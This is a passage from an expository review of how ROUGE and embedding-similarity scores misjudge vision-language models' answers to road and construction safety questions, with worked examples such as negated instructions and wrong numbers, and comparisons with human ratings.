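Each product measures how much meaning the two texts share along one axis. For the two crosswalk instructions, the axes for roads, crossings and stopping would all add to the sum. If the model had an axis that separated doing something from not doing it, that axis could subtract only its own product. The sum would be negative only if the disagreements outweighed the agreements.

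Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection, that some cosines are arbitrary. They studied simple linear models of the kind used to recommend products. Such a model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two embeddings, one for the user and one for the item. Multiplying the first number in every user embedding by 10 and dividing the first number in every item embedding by 10 leaves every dot product, and so every prediction, the same, but it changes the cosines between item embeddings.

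Steck and colleagues analysed two training methods. One doesn't favour any particular scaling of the embeddings. In an extreme case, a permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, as if no two were similar. The other method gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of meaning.

Their proof covers only linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep ones. They suggest training the model on cosine similarity itself as one remedy. Sentence models trained with the contrastive loss above already do this, so rescaling one number in the embedding would change the cosines and therefore the loss. The objection applies more strongly to BERTScore, because models such as BERT are trained to predict missing words, not to produce meaningful cosines.

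### Why the model has to be named

Aynetdinov and Akbik recommend all-mpnet-base-v2 for SemScore. Lu and colleagues used paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2 for IDKB, a sensible choice because its questions are in nine languages. But the two models produce scores on different scales, so a SemScore of 0.60 in IDKB is not equivalent to 0.60 from all-mpnet-base-v2.

Lu and colleagues also compare each answer with several references, including some reworded by GPT-4o, and keep the highest SemScore, following Lin's rule for ROUGE. They call the measure cosine distance, but keeping the highest value makes sense only for cosine similarity.

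Even with the same embedding model, the way a text's embedding is computed affects the result. Aynetdinov and Akbik tried SemScore with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to produce sentence embeddings. The score's Kendall correlation with human ratings of whole models was 0.87 when they averaged the token embeddings and 0.76 when they used only the embedding of a special token that stands for the whole text.

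BERTScore also requires choosing which of the language model's layers to take embeddings from. Zhang and colleagues chose a layer for each model by testing on machine translations. For RoBERTa-large, their default for English, they chose layer 17 of 24. Risch and colleagues found that the first two layers of an ordinary BERT model worked best for comparing answers, while the last layer worked far better in a model trained on similarity ratings. A layer chosen for translation may therefore not be the best one for safety answers.

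The default model also changes with the language. On a benchmark like IDKB, the software would use RoBERTa-large for English, a Chinese BERT for Chinese and a multilingual BERT for the other languages. An average over all questions would then mix scores from three different scales, although rescaling each language with its own baseline would reduce the problem.

BERTScore results also depend on software versions. A change in how one widely used library handled spaces before words lowered BERTScore's agreement with human ratings until its developers adjusted their package. The developers ask researchers to report the code that the program prints with each result, which records the model, layer, idf setting and software versions.

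### Long answers

Many of the models behind BERTScore accept at most 512 tokens, including two special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. According to PyPI, the program cuts off anything after the first 510 tokens. Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, another version of the program, lets the user set a maximum length and trims longer texts to fit. Sentence models and cross-encoders also have input limits, and a cross-encoder must fit both the answer and the reference within a single limit.

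Most reference answers about road hazards are far shorter than 510 tokens, but a vision-language model may write several paragraphs. If the instruction to stop comes after a description of the weather, the road and every vehicle in the picture, the program could cut off the instruction, score only the description and still return a normal-looking number. Zhang and colleagues suggest using XLNet, a language model that accepts much longer texts, for such cases. Counting each answer's tokens before scoring shows whether any answers need it.

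## Where the two scores disagree on a single answer

ROUGE and embedding scores can differ widely on the same answer because ROUGE counts shared words, while an embedding score mostly reflects shared subject matter. The table sorts four answers to the crosswalk question by whether each score is high or low. The reference answer is still "Slow down and stop before the crosswalk because a pedestrian is crossing."

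| | High embedding score | Low embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| High ROUGE | Answer B: "Do not slow down or stop before the crosswalk because no pedestrian is crossing." Dangerous; both scores mislead. | "Slow down and stop the music because a baby is sleeping." Wrong; ROUGE misleads. |
| Low ROUGE | Answer A: "Brake to a halt; someone is walking across the road ahead." Correct; ROUGE misleads. | "Check the tyre pressure once a month." Wrong; neither score misleads. |

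The answers in the top row have ROUGE-1 scores of 0.77 and 0.70, and those in the bottom row have scores of 0.26 and 0.21. The values in the embedding columns are estimates based on the experiments below, because exact values depend on the model.

Answers like the one about the sleeping baby are rare, because a vision-language model that reuses most of the reference's words is normally describing the same scene. The other three cells are common, and each can hold both right and wrong answers. For example, "Give way" is correct but scores low on both measures, like the tyre pressure advice, because it shares no words with the reference and gives an embedding little to capture.

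### Disagreement and shared error

A benchmark can find disagreements automatically by comparing ranks, since the two scores have different scales. It can sort all the answers by each score, then list those in the top quarter on one and the bottom quarter on the other. Answer A would probably be on that list, and a person reading it could see that it is correct.

The list doesn't show which score is right. The answer "Keep driving; the person on foot will wait for you" shares only the word "the" with the reference but is about the same situation, so it could easily appear next to answer A. For that answer, the embedding score would be the misleading one.

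In a shared error, both scores are high and the answer is dangerous. Neither comparing nor averaging the scores reveals it. Answer B is at risk of this error because reversing an instruction changes only a few words, while restating it changes many. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original instruction, and full restatements about 0.06. Answer B's overlap with the reference is 0.63 and answer A's is 0.15, which fits this pattern.

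Frias also combined cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap in a formula to detect altered instructions. Its accuracy, with altered and faithful rewrites weighted equally, was 75% on one set of texts but 53% on a set from a separate writing session, barely better than guessing. The relationship between wording and meaning had changed between the two sets, so a rule that works on one benchmark's answers may fail on another's.

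### Nine kinds of answer

The table gives an example of each kind of answer that one or both scores handle badly. Each example uses the crosswalk reference unless it gives another.

| Kind of answer | Example | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | Safer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | Answer A | Yes | 0.26 | Embedding score |
| Negation | Answer B | No | 0.77 | Neither |
| Left for right | "A cyclist is coming up on your right." (Reference: "A cyclist is coming up on your left.") | No | 0.88 | Neither |
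| Wrong number or unit | "The speed limit is 80 miles per hour." (Reference: "The speed limit is 30 miles per hour.") | No | 0.88 | Neither |
| One hazard omitted | "A parked van, a wet road and a cyclist." (Reference: "A child at the kerb, a parked van, a wet road and a cyclist.") | Partly | 0.78 | Embedding score, but only weakly |
| Short correct answer | "Stop for the pedestrian." | Yes | 0.38 | Embedding score |
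| Padded correct answer | "The weather is clear and the road is dry. Slow down and stop before the crosswalk because a pedestrian is crossing. Always drive carefully." | Yes | 0.67 | SemScore |
| General caution | "Slow down and be careful because the road ahead may be dangerous." | Too vague | 0.42 | Neither |
| Honest uncertainty | "I cannot tell from this image." | Yes, if the picture is unreadable | 0.00 | Neither |

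The dangerous or wrong answers about the crosswalk, the cyclist and the speed limit all score higher on ROUGE-1 than every fully correct answer in the table.

### Correct paraphrases

Embedding scores have their clearest advantage over word overlap on paraphrases. In Aynetdinov and Akbik's example about someone who has arrived safely, the top-graded reply gets a ROUGE-L of only 0.14.

Risch and colleagues tested pairs of answers with no words in common. On English pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the Pearson correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.10 for ROUGE-L and 0.48 for a bi-encoder. The gap was smaller on another dataset, NQ-open, where the correlations were 0.14 and 0.23. An embedding score is therefore more reliable for paraphrases, but it is still wrong on many individual answers.

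Radiology reports are a close parallel to safety answers because they list short findings, and one word can reverse any of them. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewrites of each of 599 reports, one with synonyms and one with antonyms. ROUGE-L was higher for the correct (synonym) rewrite in 47.25% of cases and ROUGE-1 in 44.74%, both slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

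### Negation and reversed instructions

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how often embedding models place a sentence nearer to a close paraphrase than to a negated copy. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the model behind SemScore, the paraphrase was nearer 71% of the time. Eight newer models averaged 77%.

People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", as almost identical in meaning. Eight of nine models gave a negated version of the original a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same.

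Cao also used a harder test in which the correct paraphrase can combine a negation with an opposite, as "do not drive on" does for "stop". Each item had three candidates, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. all-mpnet-base-v2 was right 31% of the time, and the best model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, was right 82% of the time, so choosing a newer embedding model can help a lot.

A negated answer can also be close to the reference in an actual grading task. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used the model GTE-large to compare several sentences with a reference answer, and found that only the language model's own conclusion was closer to the reference than the reference's negation was.

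Two larger tests seem to conflict. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models on automatically edited sentences. The models scored the edited sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase in 29% of cases for negation and 31% for antonyms, the two worst results among five kinds of edit. But in *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) found negation the easiest of four kinds of edit across 14 models and more than 275 languages.

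This is probably because the tests make different comparisons. Michail and colleagues compared a sentence in another language with its English translation and with an edited copy of that translation. The two English sentences have nearly the same wording, so only their meaning separates them. Li and colleagues compared a near copy with the wrong meaning to a paraphrase with the right one. Answers B and A differ in the same way.

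Frias tested the effect of wording directly, with nine embedding setups. When reversals kept most of the original words and restatements replaced them, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When both changed about the same amount of wording, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36. These tests were small, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator, but they suggest that embeddings contain information about reversals and that differences in wording usually obscure it.

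With wording matched, the two strongest models had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful text scores above a randomly chosen altered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means every altered text scored above every faithful one.

Wrong answers can still pass when a grader requires a minimum similarity score. Frias examined the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a software library for building language model applications. The grader accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

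Another program that Frias audited was supposed to flag rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction. It missed all 56 altered instructions. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96. The altered instructions scored between 0.83 and almost 1.00, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so no pass mark could have separated them well.

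The program did even worse on weakened instructions than on negated ones. When "must" became "should", the AUROC was 0 on one set of texts and 0.125 on the other. This matters for questions about driving rules because in Britain's Highway Code, "must" marks a legal duty and "should" marks advice.

Long answers make reversals harder to detect because the unchanged words dominate the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while a negation gave 0.98. Michail and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale, with accuracy falling by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in which only one sentence was changed.

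### Training a score to respond to negation

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, tried to fix the problem through training. They collected 68,780 sentence pairs, half negations and half paraphrases, and used most of them to fine-tune two scores. NegMPNet is a fine-tuned version of all-mpnet-base-v2 and works like SemScore. NegBLEURT is a fine-tuned version of BLEURT, a language model that reads both texts and predicts a quality rating directly.

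They then ran the scores on machine translations with deliberate mistakes. The table shows the weighted drop in score that each mistake caused. A larger number means the score was more sensitive to that mistake.

| Mistake | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.64 |
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Added text | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
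| Removed noun | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Changed number | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

With the original model, the score dropped only about a seventh as much for a negated sentence as for an unrelated one. For BERTScore, the ratio was 0.21 for negation and 0.15 for antonyms. The extra training made the model much more sensitive to negation and, to a lesser extent, to antonyms, but the resulting model, NegMPNet, still barely responded to changed numbers or missing nouns. It also became worse at retrieving relevant documents, and Anschütz and colleagues say it needs more work before anyone uses it directly as an evaluation score.

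Cao found a partial fix that takes less compute, which is to give more weight to the numbers in an embedding that change most when a sentence is negated. Weights learned from 200 training examples raised the accuracy of all-mpnet-base-v2 on the harder test from 32% to 45%. This accuracy is better than guessing but too low for scoring safety answers.

A score may also change because a word was added, regardless of what the word means. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) controlled for this by inserting either "not" or a harmless article such as "the" at random places in a sentence. An MPNet model separated the two kinds of insertion poorly, and with FastText, an older model, the sentences with "not" stayed closer to the original than those with an article. A Dutch model separated them almost perfectly on short descriptions of skills. Many of the altered sentences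 were ungrammatical, so the results may not carry over fully to normal answers.

### Left for right, and who gives way

Replacing "left" with "right" changes one word, and the two words appear in very similar contexts, so neither score is likely to drop much. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested a similar mistake in reports on spine scans by changing the level of the spine where a problem occurs, for example from L4-L5 to L2-L3. This error would send a surgeon to the wrong place, but it lowered BERTScore by only 5.3%. Replacing words with harmless synonyms lowered it by 6.6%, as did reversing a finding.

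Swapping two road users is a related error. If the reference is "The car must give way to the cyclist" and the answer is "The cyclist must give way to the car", ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.00 because the words are identical. ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, only falls to 0.75. Li and colleagues found that sentences with swapped roles scored at least as close as a true paraphrase in 21% of cases, a lower rate than for negation. But in tests by Michail and colleagues, where the wording was nearly equal, role swaps were harder than negation.

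### Wrong numbers and units

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, built 1,000 questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question has two answers that differ only in the number, in this case 20% and 5%. They embedded the question and both answers with 13 models and checked whether the correct answer was closer to the question. The models' average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

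Speed limits usually have two or three digits. On two-digit numbers, an MPNet model scored 49.9%, and the best of the 13 models scored 55.2%. On three-digit numbers, the highest score was 53.9%.

This test is harder than marking against a reference in one respect, because it requires recognising that 20 is more than 15. With a reference, a correct speed limit normally repeats the number exactly. But Anschütz and colleagues did compare texts with a reference, and changing a number had almost no effect on all-mpnet-base-v2. Frias also found AUROC values of 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities, so texts with the wrong quantity usually scored higher than faithful rewrites.

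ROUGE drops when a number changes, but only by as much as it would for any other word. If the reference is "Leave a gap of 70 metres", the answer "Leave a gap of 7 metres" scores 0.83. ROUGE can also score an answer with the wrong unit above a correct conversion. If the reference is "The speed limit is 30 miles per hour", the wrong answer "The speed limit is 30 kilometres per hour" scores 0.88, while the correct conversion, "The speed limit is 48 kilometres per hour", scores 0.75.

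### Missing hazards

The ROUGE penalty for a missing hazard depends on how many words the reference uses for it. Leaving "a child at the kerb" out of the list in the table lowers ROUGE-1 from 1.00 to 0.78. Leaving out "a cyclist" lowers it only to 0.92, even if the cyclist is about to ride in front of the car.

ROUGE also scores an incomplete copy higher than a complete paraphrase. The paraphrase "There is a kid by the road, a stationary van, slippery tarmac and someone on a bike" names all four hazards but scores 0.45.

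Embedding similarity is better than word overlap at telling a paraphrase from a sentence with a detail missing. In tests by Li and colleagues, a sentence with a detail removed scored at least as high as a true paraphrase in only 10% of cases. But removing a noun lowered the all-mpnet-base-v2 score by only 0.04, about as much as adding text did, so a high embedding score is weak evidence that an answer includes every hazard.

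### Short answers and padded answers

*QAScore* (Ji, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which ROUGE scores a short but usable version of a question below one that can't be answered. The reference is "What is the address of DCU?", where DCU is a university in Dublin. The usable version, "address of DCU", gets a ROUGE-L of 0.67, while the unanswerable "What is the address of" gets 0.91.

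"Stop for the pedestrian" has the same problem. It gives the action and the reason, but its length alone caps its ROUGE-1 at 0.50. For a short answer like this, an embedding score should usually be the better guide, but it is less useful when the long reference contains several separate instructions, because the short answer may really be incomplete.

The choice of embedding score matters for padded answers. When Palau and colleagues added standard headers and repeated sentences to their reports without changing any findings, BERTScore fell by 11.5%, nearly twice as much as when a finding was reversed. Each extra token with no good match lowers BERTScore's precision.

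SemScore's model seems more tolerant of repetition. In the results from Anschütz and colleagues, repeated words lowered its score by at most 0.02. But tolerance of extra text is a problem when that text is dangerous. The "added text" mistakes in their table belong to the test's critical category, but they lowered the score by only 0.04.

ROUGE can score a wrong answer above a correct one. The padded answer in the table is correct but scores 0.67, while "Slow down and stop before the crosswalk because a pedestrian is crossing, then reverse" scores 0.92 because it adds only two words to the reference.

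### General caution and honest uncertainty

The answer "Slow down and be careful because the road ahead may be dangerous" would fit almost any picture in a driving benchmark. It doesn't mention the pedestrian or tell the driver to stop, yet its ROUGE-1 of 0.42 is well above answer A's 0.26. It is likely to get some credit for embedding similarity too, since it is about driving, danger and slowing down. A model could get a fair average on both scores by repeating this sentence without using the pictures.

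*RadRef* (2026) tested an extreme version of this with chest X-rays. For each X-ray, it scored an uninformative report containing no findings and a report by MAIRA-2, a vision-language model for radiology. The uninformative report scored higher in 1.0% to 90.7% of cases, depending on the scoring method. The methods had agreed about equally well with an existing set of expert judgments, so that agreement did not reveal the problem.

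When a photograph is too dark or blurred, "I cannot tell from this image" can be the best answer. If the reference describes the scene anyway, perhaps because its writer saw a clearer version, the honest answer gets 0 on ROUGE-1 and probably a low embedding score. A confident guess about a pedestrian would score higher on both, even if the model had no basis for it.

The embedding score is more reliable than word overlap if the reference also expresses uncertainty. With the reference "The picture is too dark to see the road", the honest answer shares no words but has a related meaning, so it is another paraphrase. Partial uncertainty is harder to score. Frias counts the change from "must" to "should" as hedging, and the audited program handled that change badly. If an embedding model responds just as weakly to "may", then "A pedestrian may be crossing" and "A pedestrian is crossing" could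 get nearly the same score, although the driver would learn that the model is unsure only from the first.

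## How far each score agrees with human judgement

Examples show that both scores can misjudge a single answer badly, and comparisons with human ratings of real answers show how often this happens. The results depend heavily on whether the comparison covers whole models or single answers.

### The SemScore study

The paper that introduced SemScore also contains the main evidence for it. Aynetdinov and Akbik used 252 text-only instructions, such as requests for a blog post, some code or the answer to a logic problem. Human experts had written a reference answer for each instruction. Twelve language models responded, ranging from LLaMA and the original GPT-3, which were not trained to follow instructions, to GPT-4.

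People graded each response from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid). The grades for eight of the models came from an earlier study. For the other four, one expert gave most of the grades and a second graded a sample as a check. Both were PhD students in computer science. Their kappa was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Aynetdinov and Akbik turned the grades into numbers and averaged them for each model, then averaged each automatic score in the same way. Each correlation therefore compares 12 human averages with 12 automatic ones. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so Kendall's τ converts directly into a number of mistakes:

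pairs in the wrong order = 66 × (1 − τ) / 2

| Score | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 | 7 |

SemScore matched the human ordering on three more pairs of models than ROUGE-L and one more than BERTScore. With so few models, replacing one or two of them could change which score comes first. At the bottom of the ranking, all three scores wrongly placed LLaMA above the original GPT-3.

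In five of its seven mistakes, ROUGE-L placed GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo below an older model. People ranked these two first and second, while ROUGE-L ranked them third and fifth. The newer models may have written longer answers or used wording further from the references, both of which lower ROUGE scores.

### Why model averages say little about single answers

The top-graded reply about someone arriving safely had a ROUGE-L of only 0.143. Aynetdinov and Akbik give all three scores for five more examples, and one of them, a social media post, has the same ROUGE-L and top grade.

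| Task | Human grade | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a post inviting people to join a project | A | 0.722 | 0.654 | 0.143 |
| Find an example of a Python loop | A | 0.490 | 0.665 | 0.250 |
| Name the genres of a television series | B | 0.913 | 0.855 | 0.667 |
| List words that fit a pattern of letters | C | 0.423 | 0.604 | 0.222 |
| Name the part of speech of a word | D | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0.000 |

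The answer graded B got the highest value on every score, although it added a wrong genre to three correct ones. SemScore gave nearly the same value to the Python answer, graded A, and the word list, graded C. The five examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but in the same study SemScore ordered 62 of 66 pairs of models correctly.

Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose an automatic score equals the human rating plus a random error. If V is the variance of the human ratings and E is the variance of the errors, then:

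r = √( V / (V + E) )

In an invented example, V is 0.10 and E is 0.36. Real differences between models account for 0.01 of V, and differences between answers by the same model account for the other 0.09. For single answers, r is √(0.10 / 0.46), or 0.47, which is mediocre.

Averaging each model's scores over 252 answers divides E by 252, giving 0.0014. It also divides the 0.09 by 252, but it doesn't shrink the differences between models, so V falls only to 0.0104. The correlation becomes √(0.0104 / 0.0118), or 0.94, about the same as ROUGE-L's in the SemScore study. A score can therefore rank models well even if it is a poor measure of single answers.

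The calculation assumes that errors are random. If a model always writes long answers, ROUGE makes the same error every time, and averaging does not remove it.

Averages also hide rare mistakes, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. Suppose a model reverses the correct advice in 2% of its answers, and a metric gives those answers 0.7. A perfect metric would give them 0, but that would lower the model's average by only 0.014.

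There are other reasons not to apply the SemScore result to pictures of hazards. Some of the 12 models were so weak that they often failed to respond to the instruction at all, and an embedding score easily detects an irrelevant answer. A vision-language model asked about a crossing will usually write about the crossing, and its mistakes will be in details, such as the wrong side of the road or a missed cyclist. It can also misread the picture and give a fluent, relevant but false answer, an error that a text-only test can't include.

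Agreement can vary by task even within one study. Aynetdinov and Akbik split the results for four of the models by the application that inspired each instruction. Across applications, SemScore's correlation with human grades ranged from 0.333 to 1, and ROUGE-L's from 0.183 to 1. These correlations are very uncertain because each is based on only four models.

### Agreement on single answers

Risch and colleagues tested scores on single pairs of answers, which people had sorted into three classes of similarity or correctness. They reported results for pairs with no words in common separately from the rest. The table shows Pearson's r for two of their datasets. SAS is their cross-encoder.

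| Score | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore with an ordinary BERT | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| One human rater against another | 0.61 | 0.68 | – | – |

When the answers share words, the bi-encoder, which works like SemScore, loses most of its advantage over ROUGE-L, and on NQ-open it falls slightly behind. A German dataset showed a similar pattern. ROUGE-L got 0.16 and the bi-encoder 0.39 on pairs without shared words, compared with 0.54 and 0.56 on pairs with shared words.

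On the SQuAD pairs that share no words, two people's ratings correlated at only 0.61, so the 0.56 for SAS is close to what one could expect from a second rater.

NQ-open is a better guide to marking than SQuAD. Each SQuAD pair contains two answers that people wrote to the same question, so it mostly tests whether a score recognises different wordings. In NQ-open, one answer is the reference and the other is a model's answer, which may be wrong. BERTScore, the bi-encoder and SAS all agreed less with people on NQ-open, where 85% of the pairs had no words in common. Most of the answers in both datasets are much shorter than advice about a road hazard.

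*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) reports a test much closer to safety question answering. Patients had sent photographs of skin problems or wounds with a written question. In one case, a deep cut was still swollen after six weeks, and the doctor who wrote the reference answer suspected an infection and recommended urgent care. Three vision-language models answered the questions, and practising doctors rated each English answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. Every question had at least two reference answers from doctors. The study also included health questions without pictures. The table shows Kendall's τ between each score and the overall rating. BERTScore was calculated against the best-matching reference.

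| Score | Skin photographs | Wound photographs | Text-only health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge model | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.04 means that ROUGE-1 ranks about 52% of pairs correctly, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For the wound photographs, BERTScore ranks about 59% correctly and the judge model 68%. BERTScore is better than ROUGE in all three columns, but it still agrees only weakly with doctors about wounds.

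Yim and colleagues also compared the models' answers in pairs and checked whether each score predicted the doctors' verdict of win, loss or tie. On wounds, BERTScore was right 45% of the time and ROUGE-L 44%, so BERTScore's advantage almost disappeared. They counted any score difference below 0.05 as a tie, which could hide real differences in BERTScore because its raw values lie close together.

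On the Chinese version of the wound questions, one medically trained rater judged whether each answer was consistent with the references. The correlation (τ) with those judgments was −0.01 for ROUGE-L and 0.10 for BERTScore. Consistency with the references is a narrower criterion than overall quality, and it should have suited scores that compare an answer with a reference.

Correlations can even be negative when many answers are acceptable. *Defeasible Visual Entailment* (2024) studied a task in which a model writes a sentence that strengthens or weakens a claim about a picture. For both models tested, ROUGE-L and BLEU gave lower scores to the sentences that people preferred. Most hazard questions are less open than this, but a request for "one piece of advice for this driver" could be nearly as open.

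Arabzadeh, Bigdeli and Clarke (2024), in *Adapting Standard Retrieval Benchmarks to Evaluate Generated Answers*, give more encouraging evidence for embeddings. They used passages that people had graded from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. Passages with higher grades were, on average, more similar to another good passage with all three embedding models they tried. But these are averages, so a poor passage can still score above a good one.

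### When ROUGE becomes a pass mark

Poor agreement on single answers is a serious problem when researchers use a score to label answers as right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this practice in research on hallucination detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model's answer is false. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3.

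The ROUGE-L pass mark of 0.3 penalises long answers. If the reference has three words and the model's answer contains all three in order, ROUGE-L is 6 / (a + 3), where a is the number of words in the answer. The score falls below 0.3 once the answer has more than 17 words, even if every word is true. In the study's data, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed.

The study then relabelled the answers with a judge model, GPT-4o mini. One common detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to its own words. On Mistral 7B's answers to the NQ-open questions, this detector's AUROC was 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels, where 0.5 is chance. The paper reports a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower figure. The drop is 31% of the starting value. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the same detector's average AUROC over three datasets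 hardly changed, at 0.715 and 0.725.

Some detectors scored well mainly because they responded to answer length. The output of one, eRank, had a correlation of 0.80 with the length of Mistral's answers. Its AUROC on NQ-open fell from 0.925 under ROUGE's labels to 0.678 under the judge's labels, because ROUGE had marked long answers as false and eRank had flagged them. Repeating the same sentences four times raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding false information.

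Three people also checked 200 of the answers. Their agreement with the judge model was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

The study measured how well several scores separated answers that the judge marked correct from those it marked incorrect. ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, while BERTScore had 0.769 and 0.730, so switching to BERTScore would not have solved the problem. On short factual answers, word overlap can match the judge's verdicts better than embedding similarity does. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so much of the problem seems to come from applying one fixed threshold to answers of very different lengths. A safety benchmark that passed every answer above a fixed ROUGE score would likewise favour models that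 write briefly.

### Two studies of construction hazards

Two studies of building sites let us compare BERTScore with other measures on actual hazard answers. The first, *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (Adil, Lee and colleagues, 2025), showed 1,100 photographs to ten vision-language models and asked each model to list the hazards, rate their severity and suggest remedies. GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference answers, and a human expert corrected them. A judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then graded each answer for completeness, accuracy and clarity.

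| Model | BERTScore | Cosine similarity | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.888 | 0.729 | 0.671 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.891 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4o | 0.906 | 0.730 | 0.612 |
| InternVL2 8B | 0.881 | 0.700 | 0.531 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.892 | 0.700 | 0.523 |
| InternVL2 4B | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.859 | 0.684 | 0.480 |
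| InternVL2 2B | 0.866 | 0.658 | 0.439 |
| InternVL2 1B | 0.857 | 0.622 | 0.361 |

The ten BERTScores differ by at most 0.049, while the judge's grades differ by up to 0.310. The judge gave the smallest model little more than half the top grade, but a reader who saw only the BERTScores might conclude that it is nearly as good as the best model. Rescaling with a baseline of about 0.83 would spread the BERTScores from roughly 0.16 to 0.45.

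BERTScore and the judge rank 35 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order and 8 in the opposite order, and 2 pairs are tied. Cosine similarity agrees slightly better with the judge, with 6 pairs reversed.

Five of BERTScore's eight reversals are between an OpenAI model and a Google one. BERTScore ranks both OpenAI models above all three from Google, while the judge ranks neither OpenAI model above any of them. An OpenAI model drafted the references, and OpenAI's newer models may share its phrasing, which would raise their BERTScores. The judge is a Google model that gave its own answers the highest grade. Either bias could produce this pattern, and determining which ranking is closer to the truth would require human grades.

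The study also gives scores for single answers. For a photograph of a worker handling electrical cables, the reference lists two hazards, electrocution and a possible lack of protective equipment. InternVL2 8B named only electrocution, but its answer had a cosine similarity of 0.90, the highest of the four examples. A GPT-4o answer that named both hazards at an open trench got 0.84. The judge gave the incomplete answer 0.72 and the complete one 0.88.

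The second study has a better measure of correctness. Adil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification*, asked six small models to choose from four categories of hazard in 1,833 photographs and explain their choices. Each choice could be marked correct or incorrect, so the researchers could calculate an F-score. They used BERTScore only for the explanations. GPT-4o drafted the references, and a trained annotator revised them.

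Each model was tested with and without the positions of workers and machines added to its instructions. An object detector, a program that finds them in a picture, supplied the positions.

| Model | Hazard F-score, no detector | BERTScore, no detector | Hazard F-score, with detector | BERTScore, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 34.5% | 0.63 | 50.6% | 0.82 |
| Qwen-3-VL 4B | 37.4% | 0.56 | 46.3% | 0.80 |
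| InternVL-3 2B | 28.7% | 0.52 | 41.6% | 0.74 |
| SmolVLM 2B | 26.2% | 0.61 | 40.6% | 0.76 |
| Qwen-3-VL 2B | 30.3% | 0.57 | 38.7% | 0.78 |
| InternVL-3 1B | 19.4% | 0.46 | 34.2% | 0.62 |

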